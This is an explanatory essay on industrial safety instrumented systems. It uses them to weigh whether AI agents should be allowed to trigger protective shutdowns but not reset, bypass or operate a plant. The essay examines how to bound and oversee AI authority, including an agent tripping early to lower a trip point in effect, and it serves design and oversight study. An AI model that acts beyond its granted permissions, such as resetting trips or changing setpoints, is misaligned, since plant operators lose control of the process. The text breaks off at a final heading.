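# Should AI agents be allowed to trigger protective shutdowns but not run normal operations?

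## How industrial plants separate control from protection

Refineries, chemical plants and offshore platforms have two automatic systems, which engineers keep largely separate. The process control system holds temperatures, pressures, levels and flows at their intended values. The safety instrumented system (SIS) has its own sensors, logic and valves, and its only task is to bring the plant to a safe state when a dangerous condition appears. A protective shutdown of all or part of a plant is called a trip.

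An AI agent, meaning software built on a machine-learning model that can act on its own as well as give advice, belongs to neither the control system nor the protection system. Imagine a steel vessel holding flammable gas. It normally runs at 40 bar, an alarm sounds at 45, and the SIS closes the inlet at 50. A company gives an AI agent the same data as the control room: pressure, temperature, flows, valve positions and the maintenance log. With the pressure at 43 bar, below every limit, the agent predicts that the vessel will probably rupture within the hour. Should the agent be allowed to close the inlet? If so, should it also be allowed to reopen it, or to adjust the flow on an ordinary day? One possible rule, trip-only permission, would let the agent call for a trip but not operate the plant, release it after a trip, switch off its protection or change the limits that trigger that protection.

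### One pressure rise, step by step

Suppose a valve downstream of the vessel closes unexpectedly, so gas keeps flowing in but cannot leave. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a teaching text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes the order in which a plant's layers of protection respond.

The control system acts first, closing the inlet control valve a little at 41 bar, which corrects most disturbances. If the valve sticks, or the disturbance is too large or sudden, the pressure reaches 45 bar and an alarm sounds. An operator can then cut the feed from the screen or send a colleague to turn a valve by hand. Operator response is a weak layer. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, assumes that an operator typically fails to take the correct action one time in ten, and one time in a hundred where the alarms, instructions and training are exceptionally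 good. The operator also tends to rely on the control system for information, so a fault there can undermine both layers.

The safety instrumented system (SIS) acts when the pressure reaches 50 bar. Its own pressure transmitter sends a reading to its own logic, which compares the reading with the trip point and switches off the current to a small solenoid valve. The solenoid valve then releases the main shutdown valve, which a spring closes. This whole chain is a safety instrumented function (SIF), meaning one protective task of an SIS. The SIS usually sends a command to the control system as well, but the safety case does not count that command as protection.

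If the shutdown valve stays open, a mechanical relief valve lifts at a higher pressure and sends gas to the flare. The relief valve performs a safety function but is not a SIF, because it contains no electronics. If it fails too, the vessel may leak. Gas detectors then trigger the emergency shutdown system, a second SIS that acts on the whole site. It closes isolation valves, stops the main generators and cuts power to equipment that could ignite the gas. Operators can also start it by hand before anything leaks. In the most serious cases, it later disconnects the backup supplies, leaving the facility without any power. A "shutdown" can therefore mean closing one valve or cutting all power to a platform, so whoever grants permission to trip has to specify which.

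### What a safety function consists of

Every safety instrumented function (SIF) has sensors, a logic solver (usually a programmable controller) and final elements, which are the valves, motors or switches that act on the plant. HSE describes actuators as frequently the most unreliable part of a trip, and Lundteigen notes that built-in diagnostics detect 80 to 99% of a safety controller's dangerous faults but often none of a shutdown valve's. If an AI agent calls for a trip through the existing valve, the trip can still fail because of an undetected valve fault.

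A demand is a real dangerous condition that requires the function to act, such as 50 bar in the vessel. A trip without a demand is a spurious trip. The functional safety standards classify a SIF as "low-demand mode" if it faces no more than one demand a year on average, and most process shutdown functions are in this category. The vessel's shutdown valve may stay open for years and then have to close within seconds.

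The safe state is the condition in which the risk from the equipment is sufficiently reduced. For the vessel, this is a closed inlet. Some chemical plants can reach a safe state only by running until a reaction is complete rather than stopping immediately, because an interrupted reaction could run away.

A fail-safe device goes to its safe state by itself after certain foreseeable failures, such as loss of power, air supply or sensor signal. The vessel's shutdown valve is fail-safe because current holds it open and a spring closes it if the current stops. Carrone (2016) calls this philosophy "de-energize-to-trip" in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, a paper from the SLAC accelerator laboratory. US nuclear regulations (eCFR) also require a reactor's protection system to fail into a safe state, or into another state shown to be acceptable, when it loses power or its connections. This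 design means that a blown fuse can stop a healthy plant. Lundteigen treats these extra spurious trips as a consequence of putting safety before production.

Since a lone transmitter can fail, designers often fit several and choose a voting rule, which sets how many channels must signal a trip before the plant shuts down. Under one out of two (1oo2), either transmitter can trip the plant, so protection survives if one dies, but a single false high reading causes a shutdown. Under two out of two (2oo2), a single false reading can't stop the plant, but one dead transmitter prevents a trip. Two out of three (2oo3) tolerates one fault of either kind. In general, a K-out-of-N arrangement can still trip after N − K of its channels have died. Voting also applies to valves. Two shutdown valves in series on the same line vote 1oo2, because either can stop the flow.

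### How engineers count reliability

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a safety function does not act when needed. It depends heavily on testing, because many dangerous faults stay hidden until a test finds them. Suppose the vessel's SIS transmitter develops such a fault on average once in a million hours, and technicians test it once a year. A fault then goes undiscovered for half a year on average. With failure rate λ and test interval τ, the transmitter's average PFD is about λτ/2, or 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044. The logic and the valve add to the function's total PFD. If that total is 0.009 and a demand occurs once in ten years, the function will fail to act on a demand about once in 1,100 years.

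Standards sort these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The bands below come from the first edition of IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the process industry (IEC, 2003). The last column applies to functions that work continuously, where a failure rate per hour makes more sense than a probability of failure per demand.

| Level | PFD | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous) |
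|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The vessel's function, at 0.009, just reaches SIL 2. Process plants mostly use SIL 1 and SIL 2, less often SIL 3, and get the rest of their safety from several layers of protection. The IEC advises designers to avoid SIL 4 where they reasonably can, because such reliability is hard to achieve and to maintain for decades.

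These figures work best for parts that wear out, whereas software faults are design errors, present from the first day. Carrone points out that testing software for long enough to be highly confident in its reliability would be impractical. For software, a SIL therefore mainly specifies how rigorously to develop and check it, and a developer who does all of this still cannot prove that the product has reached the target.

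### Why the two systems are kept apart

Control systems cause many of the dangerous conditions that protection systems must respond to. IEC standards require designers to assume that an ordinary control system will fail dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours (about eleven years) on average. Plants separate protection from control mainly so that a control fault that creates a dangerous condition does not also disable the response to it.

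If the vessel's designers saved money by using one pressure transmitter for both systems, its reading could freeze at 39 bar. The control system would open the inlet to bring the pressure back to 40 and, because the reading did not change, would keep opening it further. The true pressure would pass 45 bar without setting off the alarm and 50 bar without closing the shutdown valve, because both rely on the same transmitter. IEC warns that failure of a shared part immediately creates a demand on the SIS, which may be unable to respond.

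The earlier figures show how much is at stake. A shared transmitter with one hidden fault per million hours would bring the vessel to an unprotected overpressure about once in 114 years. With separate transmitters, the control system's one would fail just as often, but the safety function would then have to fail as well, with its probability of 0.009, and the interval becomes roughly 12,700 years. (Both figures leave out the relief valve and every other cause of high pressure.)

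That multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. They aren't independent in a common-cause failure, where one cause disables several channels or layers at once. Extra copies of a part don't help if they share the same flaw. Carrone's example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 39 seconds into its flight sequence in June 1996. Its two inertial reference units had identical hardware and software. A number too large for its 16-bit format shut down the backup unit, and the same error shut down the active unit one 72-millisecond data cycle later.

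The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from a British industry group, puts reducing common-cause failures first among its reasons for separation and adds several practical ones. Plants change their control software far more often than their safety software, and those changes don't affect a separate SIS. A separate SIS is also easier to validate and to secure against intruders. Separation also reduces the analysis needed, because under IEC's rules any hardware or software that could harm a safety function counts as part of the SIS and has to meet the requirements of the system's highest SIL.

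Nuclear regulation also separates control from protection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item A-47* assigns protection systems to trip the reactor and start emergency cooling, and control systems to keep the plant within its limits during startup, normal power and shutdown. The federal design criteria allow the two to share a component only if the protection system would still meet every requirement for reliability, redundancy and independence after that component failed.

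Plants separate control from protection to different degrees. The 61508 Association describes four arrangements, from most to least separate. "Air-gapped" systems share no equipment and often come from different suppliers. The second arrangement adds a simple data link between the two systems. "Integrated" systems have separate controllers on one network and sometimes share an engineering workstation. "Common" systems run control and protection in the same controller. In 2017, integrated systems were spreading and common ones were still few. Lundteigen notes that even in plants with separate controllers, the process shutdown and emergency shutdown systems sometimes share a valve, each with its own solenoid to close it.

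### Where separation does not work

Railways build the whole signalling system as a safety system, to SIL 4, rather than separating control from protection. Setting a signal to green and moving a set of points are normal operations, but doing either wrongly can send one train into another. Lundteigen's general rule is that control and safety cannot always be separated where the failure of a normal operation leads immediately to a loss of safety. Machinery often works in a similar way.

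Railways still divide authority between a less trusted system that requests movement and a trusted one that decides whether to allow it. The central train operation centre, which is not safety-critical, can only request a route. The interlocking, the safety logic beside the line, grants the request if the trains, points and level crossings are in the right positions, and the centre cannot overrule it.

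Some plants do not separate control from protection because the hazard is small. In its guidance on non-power reactors, used for research and training, the NRC accepts that most can run at low enough risk without isolating the protection system from the other subsystems, though high-power test reactors may need more isolation.

### Five permissions behind the word "shutdown"

People who ask whether an AI may "control the shutdown system" can mean several different things. On the vessel there are at least five.

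| Permission | What it allows on the vessel | How plants handle it now |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Closing the shutdown valve on the inlet | The SIS trips by itself; IEC also requires a manual means, such as a pushbutton, that works without the SIS logic |
| Operate | Moving the control valve, changing the 40-bar target, starting up | The control system and the operators do this |
| Reset | Releasing the tripped valve so that the plant can restart | IEC requires the plant to stay in its safe state until a reset; HSE wants special justification for trips that reset themselves |
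| Bypass | Switching the function off, usually for a test or repair | IEC requires key locks or passwords, and an alarm or procedure that alerts the operator |
| Change a trip setting | Moving the trip point from 50 bar to, say, 55 | IEC makes trip points part of the written safety specification; HSE expects formal control of modifications |

These entries follow IEC's first edition. CENELEC's *EN 61511-1* (2017), the European version of the second edition, has since replaced it.

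Plants freely give workers permission to trigger a shutdown. Offshore platforms have emergency pushbuttons on several decks, near the lifeboats and by the helicopter deck, so that a worker who sees a fire can stop production without asking anyone. Resetting is a separate step, part of restoring and restarting the plant. The pushbutton is the closest existing equivalent to trip-only permission, except that a person has to press it.

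Bypassing a protective function is routine but hazardous. To test the vessel's transmitter, a technician closes a hand valve to isolate it from the process, and the control room blocks the function's output so that the test does not stop production. The technician then pumps the tubing up to the trip point, and the control room checks that the logic registers it. Until someone removes the block, a real rise in pressure may not trigger a shutdown. Operators therefore have to track every bypass, limit its duration and take other precautions in the meantime.

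The five can overlap. Raising the trip point far enough has the same effect as a bypass but doesn't set off the bypass alarm. An agent permitted only to operate could stop the gas by fully closing the control valve, but nothing would then hold the plant in that state until a reset.

### A fixed threshold and a learned judgement

The vessel's safety function follows a simple rule, which is to close the valve when the pressure rises above 50 bar. An engineer can test it with a hand pump at 49 and 51 bar and, if the equipment is sound, know how it will respond at every other pressure.

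An AI agent instead combines many readings into one judgement, using a very large number of internal values that training has adjusted until the model's outputs fit its examples. It might therefore respond at 43 bar, when the temperature, the flow and last week's repair together suggest danger but no single reading has crossed a limit. However, the agent's own limit is not written anywhere in the model. Twenty readings, each divided into only ten levels, make 10²⁰ combinations, and a correct answer on one does not guarantee a correct answer on a similar one. Carrone's difficulty with ordinary software is greater here, because an engineer can at least read ordinary code.

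The NRC's draft *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025) defines "predictable and repeatable" for a reactor's safety systems to mean that a given set of input signals will "always produce the same output signals", through relationships that the designer can define in advance. A trained model with fixed internal values can be repeatable. Many agents are not, because they choose outputs partly at random or carry over notes from earlier steps, so identical readings can lead to different actions. The requirement that the relationships be known in advance is harder for any learned model to meet.

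Older rules are more direct, though they apply more narrowly than they might seem to. IEC's first edition excludes artificial intelligence from SIL 2 logic solvers, but only in a clause about general-purpose controllers that a plant selects on their record of previous use. HSE's guidance, whose references date mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, covers control rather than protection. It describes using a learning system for direct process control as "novel" and calls for an adequate assessment of the risks.

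## The case for letting an AI agent stop a process but not run it

Trip-only permission adds one input to a plant's protection logic and gives an AI agent control of that input alone. On the vessel, either the SIS or the agent could then close the shutdown valve:

valve closes = (pressure above 50 bar) OR (agent calls for a trip)

The agent can never delay, veto, reset or bypass a trip, including one it triggered itself. It has no access to the control valve or the 50-bar setting. The case for this rule combines an engineering argument with precedents from oil platforms, nuclear plants, medicine and military aviation, where people or devices can stop something more freely than they can start it.

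### What the permission contains

The OR is essential because it lets either the agent or the existing protection trip the process alone. If the designers made the agent the second channel in a two-out-of-two vote, the agent would block a genuine trip whenever it failed to signal. A two-out-of-three vote would also be risky, because whenever the agent missed a danger, both other channels would have to work.

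The agent's shutdown command has to latch, meaning the inlet valve stays closed until a person resets it. Otherwise the agent could reopen the valve by withdrawing its command, which would let it restart the process as well as stop it.

Designers must also decide what happens if the agent's computer crashes. In a de-energize-to-trip design, losing the agent's signal would close the valve, so every crash would stop production. Designers could instead treat a lost signal as no request for a shutdown, which leaves the vessel with the protection it had before the agent was added.

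An agent that can only stop a process still has some influence over how the plant runs. If it calls for a trip whenever the pressure passes 42 bar, it has in effect lowered the trip point from 50 bar to 42. It can't raise the trip point, because the original trip function still acts at 50 bar.

### Why a wrong stop is usually the cheaper mistake

A needless trip of the vessel loses some production, and workers have to check and restart the equipment. The harm is usually limited because the plant ends up in a state that its designers chose as safe. However, some processes are dangerous to stop, and the lost production and extra work add up if trips are frequent.

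An operating mistake can kill people. Suppose the agent could adjust the control valve, and once a year it opened the inlet so far that the pressure reached 50 bar. The safety function would have to act each time, and it would fail to do so about once every 100 years instead of once every 1,100 years, leaving only the relief valve as protection.

An added trip input creates no such demand, and it can't prevent the existing function from acting. Of that function's PFD of 0.009, the transmitter accounts for 0.0044, and the logic and the valve for the other 0.0046. If the agent notices half of the dangerous pressure rises that a failed transmitter misses, the total falls to 0.5 × 0.0044 + 0.0046 = 0.0068. If it notices none of them, the total stays at 0.009. Even a perfect agent couldn't bring it below 0.0046, because its call passes through the same logic and the same valve. (All of this assumes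 that the agent's connection can't damage the safety logic, which is a matter of wiring and security.)

Unequal costs also mean that an agent can be wrong often and still be useful. If, to use invented figures, a needless closure cost $200,000 and a rupture cost $100 million, closing the valve would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a rupture exceeded 200,000 / 100,000,000, or 0.2%. An agent whose warnings were false 99 times in 100 would still save money, as long as closing the valve prevented the rupture in the remaining case.

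This reasoning does not extend to restarting. A mistaken reset lets gas back into a vessel that someone had a reason to shut, so resetting should be treated as an operating permission.

### Stopping work on an offshore platform

US offshore regulations in the eCFR already divide permissions this way among people. They require oil and gas companies to give everyone on a facility the authority to stop work, without fear of reprisal, when there is imminent danger. They define imminent danger as anything that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Anyone who is told to stop must comply immediately.

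Work may resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides that the danger is absent or has passed, and someone must record that decision in writing. The company must designate this person in advance and make sure everyone knows who it is. If a mobile drilling unit is working alongside a platform, one person holds authority over both.

The worker who calls a stop doesn't have to manage it. The person in charge of the job is responsible for an orderly and safe stop. Similarly, an AI agent could call for a trip, and the safety instrumented system (SIS) would carry it out in the sequence that engineers had designed and tested.

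Once the procedure has been explained at orientation, a new arrival has the same authority to stop work as the most senior engineer. The system tolerates mistaken calls because people may use this authority only in imminent danger and somebody else decides when to resume. Stop-work authority is probably the best human precedent for trip-only permission, although it often means halting a single task, such as a crane lift, rather than a whole plant.

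### Shutting down a reactor and starting it again

The contrast between stopping a process and running it is sharper at nuclear plants, where trained staff do both. International Atomic Energy Agency guidance lists tripping the reactor among a control room operator's duties, both when the automatic trip fails and in other cases that the procedures specify. The *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, an NRC training text, says every licensed operator is expected to take conservative action in abnormal reactor conditions, including a manual scram (an emergency shutdown of the reactor).

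Operators may shut down the reactor with a scram on their own initiative, and a scram is a single action with a known end state. Ordinary adjustments need more approval. Outside an emergency, a supervisor must approve every change in reactivity, the quantity that determines whether the chain reaction grows or dies out. According to the NRC manual, a second licensed operator should check the action and a senior one must oversee it directly. Operators may use only one method of changing reactivity at a time, so they should not withdraw control rods while warming up the turbine. These controls apply to lowering the power as well as raising it.

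After a trip, the IAEA guidance allows a restart only once the cause is known and a senior operations manager, shift safety engineer or shift technical adviser has independently verified that the plant is safe. The shift supervisor helps with the verification but should never have the authority to restart the reactor without it. In the more serious case where a US reactor exceeds a safety limit, a federal rule, eCFR's *Technical specifications*, requires it to shut down and forbids it to resume until the regulator, the NRC, agrees.

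In the 1990s, the owners of three US nuclear plants shut them down themselves but could not restart them without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Millstone and Salem were shut down for breaking NRC regulations and Cooper over safety concerns, according to a 1997 report by the auditor of the US Congress, quoted by the monitoring group EFMR.

A recent US rule extends part of this pattern to machines by allowing them to refuse unsafe demands on a reactor. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* reserves the controls of a commercial reactor for licensed operators. It permits load following, in which a reactor changes its output to match demand, only if an operator, an automated control system or a protection system with extra-cautious settings can immediately refuse a demand that would threaten safe operation. The precedent is imperfect because the rule also relaxes some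 requirements for human monitoring during load following, which gives automation a larger part in running the reactor too.

### Insulin pumps that could stop before they could dose

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin, but too much causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to seizures, coma or death. The danger is greatest at night, when the patient may not notice. In 2009, initially outside the United States, Medtronic introduced a pump that suspends insulin delivery for up to two hours when a glucose sensor reading falls to a preset threshold. The patient doesn't have to confirm the suspension. Today's Medical Developments (2013) quotes a Medtronic executive who called it the first diabetes technology to act automatically on sensor readings.

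In *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013) reported ASPIRE In-Home, a randomised trial of automatic insulin suspension. They assigned 247 patients with a record of night-time hypoglycaemia to a pump and sensor with the feature (121 patients) or without it (126) for three months. The initial threshold was 70 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood, and patients could set it as high as 90.

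| Result over three months | With suspension | Without suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Night-time hypoglycaemic events per patient per week | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Average size of a night-time event (depth × duration, mg/dl × minutes) | 980 | 1,568 |
| Severe events (coma, seizure or need for medical help) | 0 | 4 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous result of too little insulin) | 0 | 0 |

Night-time events were about 32% less frequent and 37.5% smaller. Average glucose over the three months, measured by a standard blood test, hardly differed between the groups, so the suspensions did not noticeably worsen overall control. The four severe events alone are too few to show a difference. Medtronic paid for the trial, and the patients knew which pump they had.

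In the trial, as in the argument for the vessel, stopping had real but limited downsides. The pumps suspended delivery about twice a day per patient, and more than half of the suspensions lasted less than five minutes. After a full two-hour suspension at night, a third of the readings were still below 70, and a pump that can only stop delivery can't raise them. Two hours after delivery resumed, 26% of the readings were above 200, which is too high.

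It was limited partly because the pump restarted itself. A sleeping patient can't approve a restart, and a long interruption of insulin would be dangerous. A strict trip-only rule would forbid the automatic restart. The pump is therefore a precedent for letting a device stop a process by itself, but not for requiring a human to restart it.

The US Food and Drug Administration approved a pump with threshold suspension in September 2013. In September 2016 it approved the first pump that adjusts background insulin delivery up and down by itself. Brown, Kovatchev, Beck and colleagues (2019) later reported a six-month trial of closed-loop systems, which automate insulin delivery, in 168 patients. An advocate of trip-only permission can cite this progression from stopping to running as evidence for starting with stops, but it doesn't support keeping an agent at that stage permanently.

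### A fighter jet that briefly takes over from its pilot

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground. It uses satellite positioning to compare the aircraft's projected path with a digital terrain map, and begins a recovery "at the last instant", according to AFRL, the US Air Force laboratory that developed it with Lockheed Martin. The recovery is always the same manoeuvre, which Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, describes as rolling the wings level and pulling up at five times the force of gravity. The system works even if the pilot is unconscious, though a conscious pilot can override it, as Defence Blog notes.

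The designers of the crash-avoidance system required it first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to avoid collisions, even though avoiding them is its purpose. This order makes sense for a device that sits idle on almost every flight, because a system that often seized the controls during low-level flying would create new dangers, and pilots would switch it off. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, encountered similar concerns when it considered the technology for airliners. It asked where such a system might interfere with normal flying, and observed that pilots are adamant about keeping final authority.

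Air Combat Command, which flies most of the US Air Force's fighters, reports that the tests finished in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits it with saving two pilots within four months, during which two other F-16 pilots died after becoming disoriented. By 2016 more than 600 aircraft had the system and it had saved four pilots. A later Lockheed Martin count, reproduced by Defence Blog, lists ten pilots and nine aircraft saved. These counts leave out needless recoveries, so they measure the system's benefits better than its drawbacks.

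An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so Auto GCAS has to fly it for a few seconds and then return control to the pilot. Permission to "stop" therefore means permission to perform one predetermined action that leads to a safe state. For the vessel, that action is closing a valve. In other plants it might be a sequence of movements, and an agent allowed only to trigger a shutdown could start the sequence but not choose its steps.

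### What people and simple devices have that an agent lacks

According to the NRC manual, reactor operators earn their authority by taking an annual examination and working at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short of that minimum must work 40 hours under instruction before returning to the controls. If an operator scrams a healthy reactor, managers can question, retrain or remove that person. They can also retrain or remove an AI agent, but it has no licence or career to lose, so responsibility for its mistakes falls on whoever gave it permission to act.

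The offshore rule weakens this objection, since it grants stop-work authority to people with very little training. But the rule also relies on workers being reluctant to use that authority. Regulators added the protection against reprisals because workers may hesitate to halt an expensive job, and that hesitation discourages needless stops as well as necessary ones. Software lacks this hesitation unless its developers build it in, and it evaluates the plant continuously, whereas a worker might raise an alarm once in a career.

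Devices are a weak analogy for a different reason, which is that testers can repeatedly recreate the conditions that trigger them. The insulin pump checks one reading against one threshold, and Auto GCAS checks one projected path against a map. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. The 1,670 recoveries therefore suggest a failure rate of at most about one in 560, provided that the test dives resembled real emergencies.

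An AI agent that combines many readings has no single condition to test. To get equally strong evidence, a company would need well over a thousand realistic cases of each kind of danger the agent is supposed to recognise, but the real vessel needs a protective shutdown only once in ten years. Researchers have tested insulin pumps that suspend delivery when an algorithm predicts low glucose. This is closer to what the agent does, but the pumps forecast only one quantity over a short period.

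Auto GCAS and the agent also differ in timing. Auto GCAS waits until a crash is almost certain, which keeps needless interventions rare. The agent is attractive mainly because it would act early, on a forecast. Acting early leaves more time for a safe shutdown, but it also makes it more likely that the agent will stop a process when the danger would have passed on its own.

These weaknesses matter mainly for the premise that an agent's mistaken stops will be rare and minor enough to accept. The record of careful people and well-tested devices is weak evidence for that premise when the agent is a learned system. The other premise, that an added input can't block the existing shutdown function, follows from the logic of OR, however poor the agent is.

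### A learned agent whose only actions are protective

In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an agent at KTH Royal Institute of Technology to defend an industrial network against hackers. (OT, or operational technology, refers to the computers that monitor and control industrial processes.) The agent could take only protective actions. The researchers built a software replica of a small plant with two water tanks, a controller for each tank and three supervisory computers. The simulated attacker starts in the office network, breaks into a supervisory computer, learns how it controls the tanks and then tampers with them.

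Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of the data packets moving between parts of the network and to and from individual machines, but it can't see the attacker. It then chooses among seven actions: do nothing, reset one of the three supervisory computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. A reset reboots the machine, renews its passwords and changes its network address, which removes the attacker's access but can briefly interrupt operations.

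Le and Stadler trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to reduce a numerical penalty. A tampered tank adds 10 points per period, and a compromised supervisory computer adds up to 3.5. Resetting a supervisory computer adds 2 points and resetting a tank process adds 3, so resetting the whole system adds 12. These penalties have the same asymmetry as the argument for trip-only permission, because needlessly interrupting one tank is a small, fixed loss, while a missed attack adds to the loss every period it lasts.

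The researchers recorded traffic on the replica for 40,000 periods, or 14 days, to find out how attacks affect it. The best version of the agent keeps 500 guesses about how far the attacker has got and updates them as new counts arrive. In simulation, it kept costs lower than both a fixed threshold rule and agents that worked directly from the packet counts. On the replica, over 20 runs against each of three types of attacker, it performed nearly as well as an idealised agent that could see everything, though it did worse than in simulation.

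Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the agent's best results depend on knowing in advance how the adversary operates, because the agent updates its guesses with a model that includes the attacker's behaviour. The researchers did not test it on other networks or other kinds of attack.

The KTH agent also has more than trip-only permission. Its resets reboot the process, so it restarts whatever it stops without anyone checking the tanks first. Under a trip-only rule, it could isolate a tank's controller, but a person would decide when to reconnect it.

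More important for a real plant, every reset in the model is safe by definition. The process always returns to normal operation afterward, and the penalty is 3 points whether the tank is half empty or about to overflow. Le and Stadler acknowledge that they have not yet considered operational safety, which would restrict what the agent may do and when. They plan to add safety constraints and to test the method on an industrial testbed with a partner company.

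## The case for letting AI run the process and keeping it out of protection

The reverse of trip-only permission is to let the AI agent operate the control valve and have a fixed threshold trigger the shutdown valve. On the vessel, the agent would adjust the inlet to hold the pressure near 40 bar while wasting as little energy as possible. A short conventional program would limit how far and how fast the agent could open the valve. The safety instrumented system (SIS) would still close the inlet at 50 bar, and the agent could neither trigger nor prevent that trip.

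Using AI for control but not for protection fits how engineers already treat control systems. They don't have to prove that a control system is safe, because they assume it will sometimes fail dangerously and build separate protection for those failures. An AI controller is therefore acceptable even if nobody can fully explain its decisions, as long as it doesn't fail much more often than the system it replaces. A safety function has to meet a stricter test because few other safeguards remain if it fails.

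### Why a learned trip is hard to verify

Engineers can check the vessel's 50-bar trip against a one-line specification. In a trained model, the training data and the loss function (the score that training tries to minimise) take the place of a written specification, according to TR 5469, a joint technical report from two international standards bodies (ISO/IEC, 2024). The developers can't show an assessor which part of the model closes the inlet when a hot vessel reaches 46 bar.

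Engineers normally give each hazard its own countermeasure and test each one separately. Developers can't do this with a single trained model. Adding examples of blocked outlets to the training data may also change the model's response to a stuck inlet valve, so they have to repeat all the earlier tests. Tests of a trained model also reveal less. In ordinary software, the structure of the code roughly matches that of the problem, and testers use both to choose their cases. According to ISO/IEC, most models learned from data lack this match, which makes many established testing techniques inefficient or useless.

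A model that passes its tests can still become unreliable later. In data drift, the inputs start to differ from the training data, for instance when a technician fits a new type of sensor with a different bias voltage. In concept drift, the inputs look the same but the right answer changes. If corrosion thins the vessel's wall, a pressure of 47 bar that was once harmless may become dangerous. Corrosion can also make a fixed threshold too high, but an engineer who discovers it knows which number to lower. With a trained model, the engineer has to collect new data, retrain the model and verify it again.

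A yearly proof test would not reveal this kind of decline. Technicians could replay recordings of past emergencies, and the unchanged model would give the same correct answers every year even though the plant had changed. If the model instead kept learning in service, its behaviour would move away from what the engineers had tested.

These difficulties matter most if an AI replaces the pressure trip. Trip-only permission keeps that trip, but the company could not take credit for the agent in its safety calculation. The earlier calculation, in which an agent cut the function's probability of failure on demand (PFD) from 0.009 to 0.0068, assumed that the agent would notice half of the dangerous pressure rises that a failed transmitter misses. Established verification methods offer no good way to demonstrate that it would notice that many.

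### Three uses of AI

ISO/IEC distinguish three ways of combining AI with safety functions. AI can carry out part of a safety function. A conventional safety function can protect equipment that an AI controls, as it would on the vessel if the agent operated only the control valve. Engineers can also use AI to design and develop safety functions without installing the AI in the plant.

A finer scale in the same report sorts these uses by how directly the AI can affect safety.

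| Usage level | Place of the AI | Example on the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, where it can make decisions | A model decides when to close the shutdown valve |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, without making its decisions | A model looks for faults in the pressure transmitter |
| B1 and B2 | Only in the development of the safety system | A model helps engineers write or check the trip logic |
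| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A model moves the control valve |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A model forecasts gas sales |

ISO/IEC also sort the technology itself into three classes. Existing safety standards fully cover Class I, which includes simple formulas whose values an engineer sets by hand. They cover Class II only in part, but developers can fill the gap with other methods. No adequate methods were known for Class III in 2024. Deep neural networks usually fall into Class II or III.

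This scheme supports AI control less clearly than advocates of AI control might hope. It offers no methods for Class III at any level from A1 to C, so an opaque model that moves the control valve is a problem too. ISO/IEC do suggest moving AI out of the safety function in some cases where developers can't establish the right answers for their tests, as often happens with reinforcement learning. One remedy is to redesign the system so that its safety no longer depends on the model, which lowers the use to Level C.

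A trip-only agent might also qualify for Level C, which includes AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. An agent that can only add trips arguably meets both conditions, as long as the company leaves it out of the safety calculation. If the company relied on the agent to reach a required PFD, the agent would be making decisions inside the safety function, at Level A1.

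### What would have to surround an AI inside a safety function

ISO/IEC prefer a sound architecture around the AI to improvements in the AI alone, and describe several safeguards that designers can use singly or together. If a learned model decided when to close the vessel's shutdown valve, the full set could work like this:

1. A monitor compares the incoming readings with the training data and flags unfamiliar combinations.
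2. Three models, which separate teams have trained on different data, vote on whether to close the valve.
3. Limiting logic overrules the vote if the models want to keep the valve open above 50 bar.
4. A supervisor, human or automatic, watches the results and switches to a backup if they leave the safe range.
5. The backup uses no AI and may do nothing more than cut the power, which closes the valve.

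The monitor is necessary because models often give wrong answers with high confidence. The vote helps only if the models make different mistakes, so ISO/IEC suggest varying the teams, data, sensors and hardware.

By the third step, the designers have rebuilt the original 50-bar trip. The models can add only an earlier closure, which a trip-only agent could provide with much less equipment. The elaborate architecture is worthwhile mainly for tasks with no simple threshold to fall back on, such as recognising a person in a camera image.

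Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, presented a version of this architecture to an industry audience. Lundteigen, who wrote the teaching text on the vessel's layers of protection, expected AI to become part of a safety instrumented function (SIF) only "in rare cases". Existing functional safety standards did not cover the stages a company would then have to add to its usual safety work: analysing the risks that the AI itself creates, preparing data, training and testing the model, monitoring its inputs and outputs in service, and deciding when to retrain it. She saw more immediate uses in slow, repetitive work, such as checking a hazard analysis against earlier ones or classifying equipment failures. She was forecasting engineering practice and did not argue that AI can never perform a safety function.

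In the same presentation, Flehmig proposed that a human should supervise the AI. One separate component would monitor the AI and another would retrain it offline. Human supervision has its own dangers. ISO/IEC give the example of a driver who takes over from a self-driving car because it seems too cautious, not knowing there is black ice on the road.

### Standards still in draft

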